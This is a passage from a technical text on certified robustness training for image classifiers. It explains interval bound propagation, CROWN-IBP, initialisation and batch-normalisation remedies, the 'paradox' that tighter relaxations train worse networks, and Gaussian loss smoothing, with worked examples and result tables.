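The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 or 0 while $\epsilon$ grows, so that the network can learn to classify before the bound loss restricts it. A final value of 1/2 also helps preserve accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same large network under three schedules for $\kappa$. The table gives their IBP results on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

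| Weight on the clean loss | MNIST, ordinary error | MNIST, uncertified | CIFAR-10, ordinary error | CIFAR-10, uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 3.45% | 9.76% | 59.41% | 71.22% |
| from 1 to 0 | 2.74% | 8.73% | 58.43% | 70.81% |
| from 1 to 0.5 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 49.01% | 72.68% |

Starting with the clean loss improved both measures on both datasets. Keeping half of it until the end cut the ordinary error on CIFAR-10 by a further nine percentage points but raised the share of uncertified images by about two points. IBP also failed to converge reliably on some architectures when trained with no clean loss and a short ramp-up.

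While $\kappa$ is above 0, the mixture may not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example network, the clean loss is 0.079 and the IBP bound loss is 1.70, so with $\kappa = 0.9$ the mixture is 0.24, below the true worst-case loss of 0.474. Certificates remain valid because they depend only on the margin bounds.

According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), later researchers considered the gradual change of $\kappa$ unnecessary, although the paper still included it among the tuned settings.

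### CROWN-IBP

Tighter bounds early in training can also prevent the initial instability. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, which avoids the slowest part of CROWN by using interval arithmetic to compute the ranges of the hidden units. It runs CROWN's backward pass only once, for the margins, and this pass takes about as long as one ordinary prediction per class.

Training then uses a weighted average of the two margin bounds,

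$$U = (1 - \beta)\, U_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, U_{\text{CROWN-IBP}},$$

and $\beta$ usually falls from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up. Both terms are valid margin bounds, so their average is valid too. In the example network, the two bounds are 1.5 and 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$ gives 1.0.

The next table compares the best schedule for each method on the same large network, with ordinary error in brackets.

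| Setting | Uncertified, IBP | Uncertified, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 8.47% (2.12%) | 7.02% (1.82%) |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 55.19% (39.22%) | 46.03% (28.48%) |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 70.81% (58.43%) | 66.94% (54.02%) |

Gowal and colleagues had reported a lower figure of 68.44% for IBP at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Zhang and colleagues asked them about it and reported that the result required an additional attack loss, and that IBP alone left 73.52% uncertified.

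The gain was largest at the small radius, where Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout. At larger radii they phased out the linear relaxation because it seemed to restrict the weights too much. When they trained a small MNIST network with the method of Wong and colleagues, its second-layer weights did not grow during training. Once $\epsilon$ passed about 0.2, the weights began to shrink and the share of uncertified images rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that weight size is linked to certified accuracy, but they did not test this separately.

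One backward pass per class is still slow for datasets with many classes. In 2020, Xu and colleagues removed this dependence on the number of classes with loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of each margin. But this faster version depends on long training. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that after only 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion left 69.7% of the test images uncertified, compared with 67.0% for IBP after the same number of passes.

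### Starting weights and inactive units

The long ramp-ups made certified training slow even though each step was fast. Gowal and colleagues, for example, trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues attributed the need for long schedules to two problems.

The first problem is the size of the initial weights. Let a layer have $n$ inputs and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. A weight layer multiplies the average interval width by $n\,\mathbb{E}|W|$, where $\mathbb{E}|W|$ is the average absolute weight. A ReLU then halves the width on average, as it does in the example network when it turns −2 to 2 into 0 to 2. From one layer to the next, the width therefore changes by the factor

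$$\frac{n}{2}\, \mathbb{E}|W| .$$

Standard initialisations give a layer with $n$ inputs weights of size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This keeps ordinary signals stable because positive and negative terms largely cancel. Interval widths depend on the absolute values of the weights, which cannot cancel, so the widths grow at each layer by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. With the common Xavier initialisation, the factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$, or 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the average absolute weight $2/n$ and the factor 1.

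The second problem is that IBP training turns too many units off. A unit that is off for the whole ball has an output interval of zero width, while a unit that is on passes on the full width of its input interval. Gradient descent can therefore tighten the bounds by switching units off, but a unit that is off for every image contributes nothing to the classification and receives no gradient. Shi and colleagues found that shorter ramp-ups worsened the imbalance between off and on units.

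Shi and colleagues' main remedy is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's inputs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images. Centring the inputs makes a unit less likely to stay off for every image. The shift and scale are computed from the unperturbed images, so IBP can treat the operation as another linear layer. They put it after every layer except the output, whereas earlier certified networks had used it in only some layers or not at all.

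They also add two penalties during the ramp-up. One keeps interval widths close to the width at the input:

$$\frac{1}{\tau k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\Big(0,\; \tau - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden layers, $\Delta_i$ is the average width at layer $i$, $\Delta_0$ is the width at the input, and $\tau$ is a tolerance of at most 1. A layer adds to the penalty only if its average width exceeds $\Delta_0 / \tau$. The other penalty compares the units that are always on with those that are always off, and grows when one group contributes much more than the other to the layer's mean or variance. Both penalties fade to zero as $\epsilon$ reaches its target, after which training uses the bound loss alone.

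Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, with 160 passes through the data and five runs per row.

| Training | Ordinary error | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 57.1% | 69.4% |
| batch normalisation after convolutions only | 57.2% | 69.2% |
| batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 53.8% | 67.0% |
| the same, with the new initialisation | 54.6% | 67.6% |
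| the same, with both penalties but standard initialisation | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| all parts together | 51.7% | 65.6% |

Batch normalisation accounts for more than half of the improvement, and nearly all of that came from adding it to the fully connected layer. The new initialisation did not help on its own. Shi and colleagues suggest that its small weights also shrink the ordinary signals, which hurts early training while $\epsilon$ is still close to zero. Combined with the penalties, the initialisation lowered the uncertified share by 0.8 percentage points, and they found it more useful in deeper networks.

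The full recipe took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, roughly a twentieth of the computing time of Xu and colleagues' CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP left 66.6% uncertified after 2,000 passes through the data. Kaulen and colleagues report that all the leading certified training methods now include Shi and colleagues' penalties. They also found that many published results came from poorly tuned settings, so differences of a percentage point or two between methods may partly reflect tuning.

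## Why gradient descent can minimise the bound

Gradient descent needs the slope of the training loss with respect to every weight. Standard software can compute these slopes almost everywhere for all the margin bounds in the last three sections. But a bound can have slopes and still be hard to minimise. At large radii, networks trained on tight bounds often have fewer certificates than networks trained on interval bounds, which are much looser. Researchers have tried to explain this by studying the shape of the bound loss as a function of the weights.

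### Differentiating interval and linear bounds

An interval bound is a chain of sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs. These are all differentiable, except the absolute value at a weight of exactly zero and the ReLU at an input of exactly zero. Backpropagation applies the chain rule to the bound just as it does to the network's scores.

In the example network, with centre $(0,0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, let $w$ be the size of each first-layer weight, $v$ each output weight and $b$ the constant. The interval bound is

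$$U = 4vw - b,$$

which is 1.5 at the starting values $v = w = 1$ and $b = 2.5$. Increasing the size of one first-layer weight raises $U$ at the rate $v = 1$, increasing one output weight raises it at the rate $2w = 2$, and increasing $b$ lowers it at the rate 1. The cross-entropy multiplies these slopes by $e^U/(1+e^U) = 0.82$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore shrinks the first-layer weights to 0.92 and the output weights to 0.84, and raises $b$ to 2.58. The margin bound falls to 0.49. After a second step it is −0.14, so the point has a certificate. The true worst-case margin, $2vw - b$, falls over the same two steps from −0.5 to −1.39.

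Wong and Kolter's backward pass adds one more operation, the quotient $u/(u-l)$, which is also differentiable because the denominator is positive for every unstable unit. Suppose we add a bias $c$ to the input of the first hidden unit. Its quotient becomes $(2+c)/4$, and near $c = 0$ the margin bound is $0.5 + c$ for positive $c$ and $0.5 + c/2$ for negative $c$. The bound has a kink at $c = 0$ because the formula contains the absolute value of an entry of $\hat\nu_1$ that is zero there. Software usually sets the slope of the absolute value at zero to 0, which gives the bound a slope of 0.75. A small gradient descent step from $c = 0$ therefore lowers $c$, which still lowers the bound.

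The 0-1 error could not guide gradient descent even if it were applied to the margin bound, because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The first gradient step above cut $U$ from 1.5 to 0.49, but the 0-1 error stayed at 1. Training therefore needs nonzero gradients from both the surrogate loss and the margin bound.

### Gradients where an attack has none

An attack that starts in the left triangle of the example network gives no gradient to the six weights into and out of the hidden units. The interval bound gives all six a gradient because it uses the upper limit of each unit over the whole ball, which is 2 for both units wherever the attack starts.

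Training on an attacked input updates a unit's weights only if the unit is on at that input. If the unit raises the margin, the interval bound uses the unit's upper limit, so the weights get a gradient if that limit is positive. If the unit lowers the margin, the bound uses the lower limit, and the gradient is zero unless the unit is on throughout the ball. A unit that is off throughout the ball gets no gradient from either method.

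### The largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector

The semidefinite bound contains $\lambda^+$, the largest eigenvalue of $M - \text{diag}(c)$ or 0 if that is negative. Software finds eigenvalues by iteration instead of a closed formula, but the gradient is simple. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix $B$ is the maximum of $q^\top B q$ over all unit vectors $q$, and an eigenvector attains it. Changing $B$ slightly also moves the eigenvector, but near a maximum a small move has almost no effect on the value. We can therefore treat $q$ as fixed, which gives

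$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial B_{ij}} = q_i q_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial c_i} = -q_i^2 .$$

For the example network with $c = 0$, the squared entries of $q$ are 1/3, 1/2, 0, 1/12 and 1/12. The dual bound is the eigenvalue multiplied by $D = 5$, plus the sum of the positive entries of $c$. Raising $c_1$ lowers the eigenvalue term at a rate of 5/3 and raises the sum at a rate of 1, so the bound falls at a net rate of 0.67. For $c_2$ the net rate is 1.5. Raising any of the other three entries would increase the bound. Raising $c_1$ by 0.67 and $c_2$ by 1.5 cuts the allowed increase in the margin from 3.06 to 2.50, close to the optimum of 2.41.

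The gradient is not unique when two eigenvalues tie for the largest. Any unit vector that combines their eigenvectors then attains the maximum, and different vectors give different gradients. For example, the largest eigenvalue of a diagonal matrix with entries $a$ and $b$ is $\max(a, b)$, which has a kink at $a = b$. Ties are common near the optimum because lowering the largest eigenvalue tends to bring it level with the next one. At the best $c$ for the example network, two independent eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.

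A step along one of these gradients may fail to lower the bound unless the step is small. Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the learning rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ during training. They found the top eigenvector with the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method that occasionally failed to converge when the leading eigenvalues were close together. When it failed, they computed a full decomposition, which was slower.

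Using the dual also changes the structure of the training problem. The original semidefinite program asks for a maximum over $P$, so training would have to minimise over the weights while maximising over $P$. Stopping the inner maximisation early would give a number that might be too low to be a bound. In the dual, both problems are minimisations:

$$\min_{\theta} \, \max_{P} \, (\ldots) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \min_{\theta,\, c} \, (\ldots).$$

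Gradient descent can therefore update $c$ together with the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues also reset the penalty strength for each pair of classes every 20 passes through the data, making it proportional to how often that pair produced the largest margin bound on the training inputs. This gave better certificates and lower error under PGD than equal penalties did.

### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

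Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested whether, among bounds that have gradients, the tightest one that is practical to compute trains the best network. On four datasets, they trained the same architecture with each of five relaxations, then certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

Three of the five appeared in the previous sections: IBP, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's relaxation with equal slopes, which the paper calls DeepZ. The fourth is CROWN-IBP with $\beta$ fixed at 1, so that the final margin bound always comes from the linear relaxation. The fifth, hBox, uses interval limits for unstable units but keeps the exact linear formula for weight layers and for units that are always on.

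To measure tightness, they computed the share of test images that each relaxation certified on a conventionally trained MNIST network, at radii from 0 to 0.07. The tightness score is the area under the curve of this share against the radius. IBP scored 0.73, which means it certified about 10% of the images on average over these radii, and CROWN scored 3.36, or about 48%. The other columns show the percentage certified after training, at $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and 8/255 for the colour images.

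| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, $\beta = 1$ | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP is the loosest relaxation but has the best result in every column. In a fifth comparison, with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead of IBP, at 41.1% against 40.4%.

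Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. The two IBP results on MNIST are the best of ten runs with different random seeds, while the other methods had one run each. On the fully connected MNIST network, IBP averaged 70.7%, practically the same as CROWN-IBP's 70.5%. On the convolutional network it averaged 86.1%, so reporting the best seed does not explain the large gap there.

Certifying with a different relaxation does not close the gap either. CROWN certified 74.0% of the images for the convolutional network trained with DeepZ, compared with 69.8% for DeepZ itself, but that is still 12 points below IBP. (The table that reports this appears to have the CROWN and DeepZ columns swapped, since only the swapped labels agree with the paper's main results.)

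The ranking depends strongly on the radius. In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a shallow network on CIFAR-10 at five radii. The table gives the share of test images without a certificate, so lower is better. The last column shows results for their own method, described below.

| $\epsilon$ | IBP | CROWN-IBP, $\beta = 1$ | Wong and Kolter's relaxation | Lee and colleagues' method |
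|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.4% | 50.2% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.8% | 64.5% | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| 6/255 | 68.8% | 71.0% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| 16/255 | 78.3% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 77.9% |

Wong and Kolter's relaxation beats IBP by seven points at the smallest radius and loses by nearly four at the largest. Jovanović and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. For the fully connected network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, DeepZ certified 92.5% of the images and IBP 89.5%. The paradox therefore arises mainly at large radii.

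### What a perfect optimiser would achieve

Jovanović and colleagues proved that a tighter relaxation could not reduce the number of certified inputs if training always found the best weights. If one relaxation is tighter than another for every network and input, then at the weights where the looser one certifies the most inputs, the tighter one certifies all of those inputs and perhaps more. The tighter relaxation's own best weights therefore certify at least as many.

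Among the five relaxations, the theorem applies most clearly to hBox and IBP, because hBox is never looser than IBP. Yet training with hBox gave 83.7% on the convolutional MNIST network, compared with 86.8% for IBP. CROWN and DeepZ are usually, but not always, tighter than IBP.

The theorem concerns a fixed set of inputs, whereas the certified shares above come from test images, so poor generalisation could in principle explain the results as well as poor optimisation could. Training losses measured by Lee and colleagues suggest poor optimisation, because the tighter bounds already did worse on the training data. They trained on CIFAR-10 and increased $\epsilon$ gradually to 8/255. The loss started at 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the order expected from their tightness. By the time $\epsilon$ reached its target, the order had reversed and IBP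 had the lowest loss of the three.

### Jumps in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues propose two properties of a relaxation that could mislead gradient descent. The first is discontinuity, which means that an arbitrarily small change to a weight can make the bound jump.

CROWN's bound jumps because of how CROWN chooses the line that bounds ReLU from below. Consider the output $-\text{ReLU}(z) + 0.25z$, where a skip connection carries $z$ past the ReLU unit. Let $z = x + w$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a trainable bias. At $w = 0$, $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the output's true maximum is 0, at $z = 0$.

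The output subtracts the ReLU, so an upper bound on the output uses a lower line for the ReLU. If $w$ is just below 0, then $u < |l|$ and CROWN uses the line $h \ge 0$. The output is then at most $0.25z$, which reaches its maximum of about 0.25 at $z = u$. If $w$ is 0 or just above, CROWN uses $h \ge z$. The output is then at most $-0.75z$, which reaches its maximum of about 0.75 at $z = l$. The bound therefore triples at $w = 0$, although the network hardly changes. The interval bound is $0.25u$ on both sides of $w = 0$ and passes smoothly through 0.25. Equal slopes also give about 0.25 on both sides.

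Gradients near the jump contain no information about it. In this example they happen to lead away from it, because the bound falls as $w$ moves away from zero in either direction. This is no longer true if the output is changed to $-\text{ReLU}(z) - 0.25z$. To the left of the jump, CROWN's bound is then $0.25(1-w)$, so gradient descent increases $w$. When $w$ reaches zero, the bound jumps from 0.25 to 1.25, and it doesn't fall below 0.25 until $w$ rises above 0.8.

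With hBox, the bound jumps when a unit changes from unstable to always on. For example, the output $h_2 - h_1$ of two identical units, $h_1 = h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + w)$, is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox ignores that they are identical and gives the bound $1 + w$. At $w = 1$ both units become linear, the terms cancel, and the bound drops from 2 to 0. But at $w = 0.9$ the bound's slope in $w$ is positive, so gradient descent lowers $w$, away from the value where the bound becomes exact.

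Jovanović and colleagues proved that the IBP and DeepZ bounds are continuous. Each step of IBP is continuous, so their composition is too. For DeepZ, continuity is in doubt only where a unit changes between stable and unstable. As $l$ approaches 0, the slope $u/(u-l)$ approaches 1 and both bounding lines approach $h = z$. As $u$ approaches 0, the slope approaches 0 and both lines approach $h = 0$.

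Jovanović and colleagues also looked for jumps during training by computing the loss at 500 closely spaced points along the gradient direction. They counted a jump where the loss changed more than ten times as much between two points as between the neighbouring pairs. With hBox, jumps were most common at the start, when many units were changing between stable and unstable. With CROWN, they became more common later, when more units stayed unstable. The finished networks trained with CROWN or hBox had far fewer jumps in the bound they were trained on. The researchers suggest that the damage had occurred earlier in training.

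A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the effect by widening IBP's intervals before every ReLU, either by a constant $\omega$ on each side or by a sawtooth that varies between 0 and $\omega$. The sawtooth adds less width, so it gives tighter bounds, but it is discontinuous. A parameter $F$ sets the number of teeth per unit length. The table gives the percentage of MNIST images certified, averaged over four runs.

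| Widening | $\omega = 0.5$ | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 82.0 | 80.0 | 73.4 |
| sawtooth, $F = 1$ | 83.1 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| sawtooth, $F = 100$ | 82.0 | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| sawtooth, $F = 1{,}000$ | 81.9 | 57.0 | 11.3 |

With few jumps, training on the tighter bound produces the better network, but with many large jumps, training collapses to 11.3%, the score of a constant answer. The collapse cannot be attributed to the jumps alone, because the sawtooth also makes the gradients larger. Between jumps, its slope is $1 + \omega F$ times that of the original interval bound, a factor of 1,001 for $\omega = 1$ and $F = 1{,}000$, which could ruin training by itself.

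### Sensitivity and smoothness

Jovanović and colleagues call the other property sensitivity. They shift the first-layer weights by a distance $\delta$ along the gradient and treat the bound as a function of $\delta$. An interval bound is piecewise linear in $\delta$. In a linear relaxation, each unstable unit contributes $-ul/(u-l)$, which is a quadratic divided by a linear function when $l$ and $u$ are linear in $\delta$. Adding these fractions over a common denominator raises the degree, and the next layer forms new quotients from the results.

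The sensitivity is an upper limit on the degree of the final fraction. For IBP and hBox it is 1. For DeepZ and CROWN, with $H$ hidden layers of $M$ units each, it is

$$2 \cdot 3^{H-1} M^H,$$

or 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 units. The interval ranges in CROWN-IBP lower the figure to 20,100. A function of high degree can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. It can also be almost straight, so a high limit on the degree does not prove that the loss is hard to minimise.

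In a random network with two hidden layers of ten units, Jovanović and colleagues found that DeepZ was tighter than IBP at every point along the search direction. Yet gradient descent on DeepZ stopped at a poor local optimum, while gradient descent on IBP reached a better value. They chose this example from several random networks because it illustrated the problem best.

IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive, which is consistent with its lead in the experiments. The two properties do not explain how the other four rank. CROWN-IBP has neither property, but in most settings it certified more images than hBox and DeepZ, which each lack only one. Jovanović and colleagues also tried many modified relaxations designed to repair one property or the other. The changes usually made something else worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

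Lee and colleagues give a related explanation based on smoothness, meaning how little the gradient changes from one training step to the next. They write the bound from any linear relaxation as

$$U = g \cdot x + \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 + a,$$

where $g$ and $a$ depend on the weights. They prove that the change in the loss gradient between two steps is at most a sum of three terms. Two of them measure how fast $g$ and its derivatives change with the weights. IBP replaces each ReLU by constant limits, so $g$ is zero and these two terms vanish. This gives IBP a lower limit on how rough its loss can be, although a higher limit for the other relaxations does not by itself make them rough.

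Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fill this gap. At each step they recorded how much the loss varied over moves of up to five times the usual step, and how much the next gradient differed from the current one in length and direction. IBP's loss varied little throughout training. The gradients were unstable early on for Wong and Kolter's relaxation and in the middle of training for CROWN-IBP. Unstable gradient directions are a particular problem for optimisers with momentum, which average the gradients of successive steps.

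The method in the last column of the earlier table is their attempt to combine tight bounds with a smooth loss. It sets more of the lower lines' slopes to zero, which makes $g$ change less. It left the fewest images uncertified at every radius except 2/255, where it came within one point of Wong and Kolter's relaxation. This result tests the explanation better than a comparison of existing relaxations does, because the method was designed to have the property in question.

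### Smoothing the loss over the weights

If jumps and local minima are the obstacle, removing them should allow tight relaxations to win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the bound loss $L$ with its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[L(\theta + n)\big],$$

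where each entry of $n$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method adds noise to the weights instead of the input, and only during training. The averaged loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order, provided that $L$ does not grow too fast. If $\sigma$ is too small, the bad local minima remain. If it is too large, the useful minima disappear as well.

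No formula gives this average for a network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite points and uses only the differences:

$$\text{gradient estimate} \;\propto\; \sum_i n_i \big[L(\theta + n_i) - L(\theta - n_i)\big].$$

Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) computes the ordinary gradient at several perturbed weight vectors and averages the results.

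RGS and PGPE can disagree at a jump. For example, suppose the loss is CROWN's bound for $-\text{ReLU}(z) + 0.25z$, with $w = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. Half of the random values of $w$ fall to the left of the jump, where the slope is 0.25, and half to the right, where it is −0.75. RGS averages these slopes to −0.25, so it increases $w$. The true slope of the smoothed bound also includes the jump of 0.5 multiplied by the density of the noise at zero, 3.99, which makes it $-0.25 + 1.99 = 1.74$. PGPE with enough samples therefore decreases $w$ and moves to the side where the bound is lower. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous.

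The paper trains a small convolutional network with ordinary gradients and with PGPE. It certifies the results with complete verification, an exact check by branch and bound, so the tightness of the training bound does not affect the test. The paper calls CROWN's relaxation DeepPoly. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
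|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

CROWN beats IBP in all four settings under PGPE, but this reversal is partly due to IBP getting worse. IBP with ordinary gradients still has the best result at the two larger radii. The starting points also differed, with the PGPE runs beginning from adversarially trained networks and the ordinary-gradient runs from Shi and colleagues' random initialisation, which suits interval bounds.

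Results for an even smaller network, with 1,100 parameters, support the explanation more strongly. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, training on CROWN's bound gave a certified accuracy of 68.5% with ordinary gradients, 82.7% with RGS and 85.0% with PGPE. IBP with ordinary gradients reached 82.5%. RGS averages gradients and leaves out the jumps themselves, so its success suggests that jumps were only part of the problem for this network.

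PGPE has the further advantage of needing no derivatives, so it works with bounds that are awkward to differentiate. Balauca and colleagues used it with α-CROWN, which adjusts the lower lines separately for each input, and reached 85.2% on the same tiny network.

### The cost of smoothing

PGPE is very slow. With 256 loss evaluations per step, it explores only 128 directions at a time, while even the small MNIST network has about 5,200 parameters. Training that network on CROWN's bound took 3.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data, or about 540 GPU-hours for the full 150 passes. More evaluations improved the result only slightly. In one comparison on MNIST, PGPE with 1,024 evaluations per step took 1,192 GPU-hours to raise an adversarially trained network's certified accuracy from 94.0% to 94.5%.

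RGS used two perturbed weight vectors per step, which only doubled the computation needed for ordinary training on the same bound and made it feasible to train a five-layer network. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, the network's certified accuracy was 45.4% with IBP, 53.2% with CROWN and ordinary gradients, and 54.9% with CROWN and RGS. Most of the gain over IBP therefore came from the tighter bound, which ordinary gradient descent could already use at this small radius. The best competing method, a mixture of an attack loss and an interval bound loss, reached 53.8%.

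Even with RGS, training the five-layer network with the tight bound took about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for IBP and just over three for the mixed method. The time saved can instead be used to train a larger network. The mixed method reached 63.2% on a seven-layer network with about 60 times as many parameters, and Balauca and colleagues considered CROWN training infeasible at that size.

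At $\epsilon = 8/255$, CROWN reached only 25.3% certified accuracy on the five-layer network even with RGS smoothing, below IBP's 29.1%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii make so many units unstable that a network needs stronger regularisation than training on CROWN's bound provides before any verifier can certify it. When they started from the IBP-trained weights and continued training on CROWN's tighter bound with RGS, certified accuracy rose slightly, to 29.3%. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the same procedure raised it from 87.7% to 88.7%, while training with CROWN and RGS from the beginning reached 87.0%.

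## Where the bound departs from the true worst-case loss

The bound loss at a robust input can be large for three reasons. Cross-entropy is positive even when the network classifies every point of the ball correctly. The bound loss also maximises the margin of each wrong class separately, and the relaxation adds slack to each margin. Only the slack can prevent a robust input from being certified, but all three affect the loss that gradient descent minimises.

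### Three gaps, with a number for each

The cross-entropy $\ln(1 + \sum_j e^{m_j})$ is positive for all finite margins. The example network has a worst-case error of 0 on the square but a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.474. This gap would remain even if we could compute the worst-case margin exactly. In the next section, we consider whether minimising a surrogate computed from the exact margin would also minimise the error.

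Maximising each margin separately makes a difference only with three or more classes. For example, suppose a linear classifier has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and its two wrong classes have margins $x$ and $-x$. Each margin can reach 1, so the exact worst-case margins are $(1, 1)$ and their cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86$. But no input makes both margins 1. The true worst case is at either end of the interval, where one margin is 1, the other is −1, and the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e + e^{-1}) = 1.41$.

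With $K$ wrong classes, this gap is at most $\ln K$. If $u$ is the largest of the exact worst-case margins, some input has a loss of at least $\ln(1 + e^u)$. The separate maxima give a loss of at most $\ln(1 + Ke^u)$, which is no more than $\ln K + \ln(1 + e^u)$. For a ten-class problem, $K = 9$ and the gap is at most $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. The hinge loss and the 0-1 error have no such gap because they depend only on the largest margin, and maximising over inputs and classes in either order gives the same result.

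All three gaps appear at once if the example network has a third class with the mirror-image margin $m(-x_1, -x_2)$. The worst-case margin for this class is also −0.5, but it occurs on the left edge of the square instead of the right.

| Quantity | Value | Increase | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst-case error | 0 | – | – |
| worst-case cross-entropy | 0.524 | 0.524 | surrogate loss |
| cross-entropy at the exact worst-case margins | 0.794 | 0.270 | separate maximisation |
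| cross-entropy at the linear margin bounds | 1.458 | 0.664 | slack |

The value 0.794 is above $\ln 2$, although both worst-case margins are negative and the network is robust. A loss below $\ln 2$ is sufficient for a certificate but not necessary.

### Slack in the example network

For the original network with two classes, the slack depends on the relaxation. The last column gives the largest $\epsilon$ at which each method certifies the point $(0,0)$.

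| Method | Margin bound | Slack | Bound loss | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | −0.50 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| semidefinite | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| linear | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| interval | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.63 |

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the same two hidden units to explain the difference between linear and semidefinite bounds. For a fixed input, the linear relaxation lets $h_1$ take any value in its range regardless of $h_2$, while the semidefinite relaxation restricts the two values jointly.

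Their relaxation differs from the earlier one based on gradients. It starts from the fact that $h = \text{ReLU}(z)$ is equivalent to three conditions:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0.$$

The last condition forces $h$ to equal either 0 or $z$, and the other two select the larger. As before, the relaxation replaces the unknowns with vectors and their products with dot products. This version works for any number of layers and uses the range of each unit's input, so its bound can depend on where the ball lies.

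On the square around $(0,0)$, both semidefinite relaxations give −0.09. They differ on the ball around $(-1, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$, where both hidden units are off and the margin is always −2.5. The gradient version gives −1.90, the new version gives −2.44, and the linear program gives the exact value of −2.5. For a single unit, the linear relaxation is always at least as tight as the semidefinite one, so the semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes entirely from the joint restrictions.

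The semidefinite bound's advantage over the linear bound grows with the size of the network if the weights are random. Suppose there are $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, each first-layer weight is +1 or −1 at random, and all output weights are 1. On the ball of radius 1 around zero, each unit's input ranges from $-d$ to $d$, so interval arithmetic bounds the output by $md$. The linear relaxation allows each unit an output of $d/2$ even at the centre, where the true output is 0, so its bound is at least $md/2$. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{m}$. When $m = d = n$, the linear bound grows like $n^2$ and the semidefinite bound no faster than $n^{1.5}$. The true maximum cannot exceed the semidefinite bound, so almost all of the linear bound on a large random network is slack.

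### Loose bounds on robust networks

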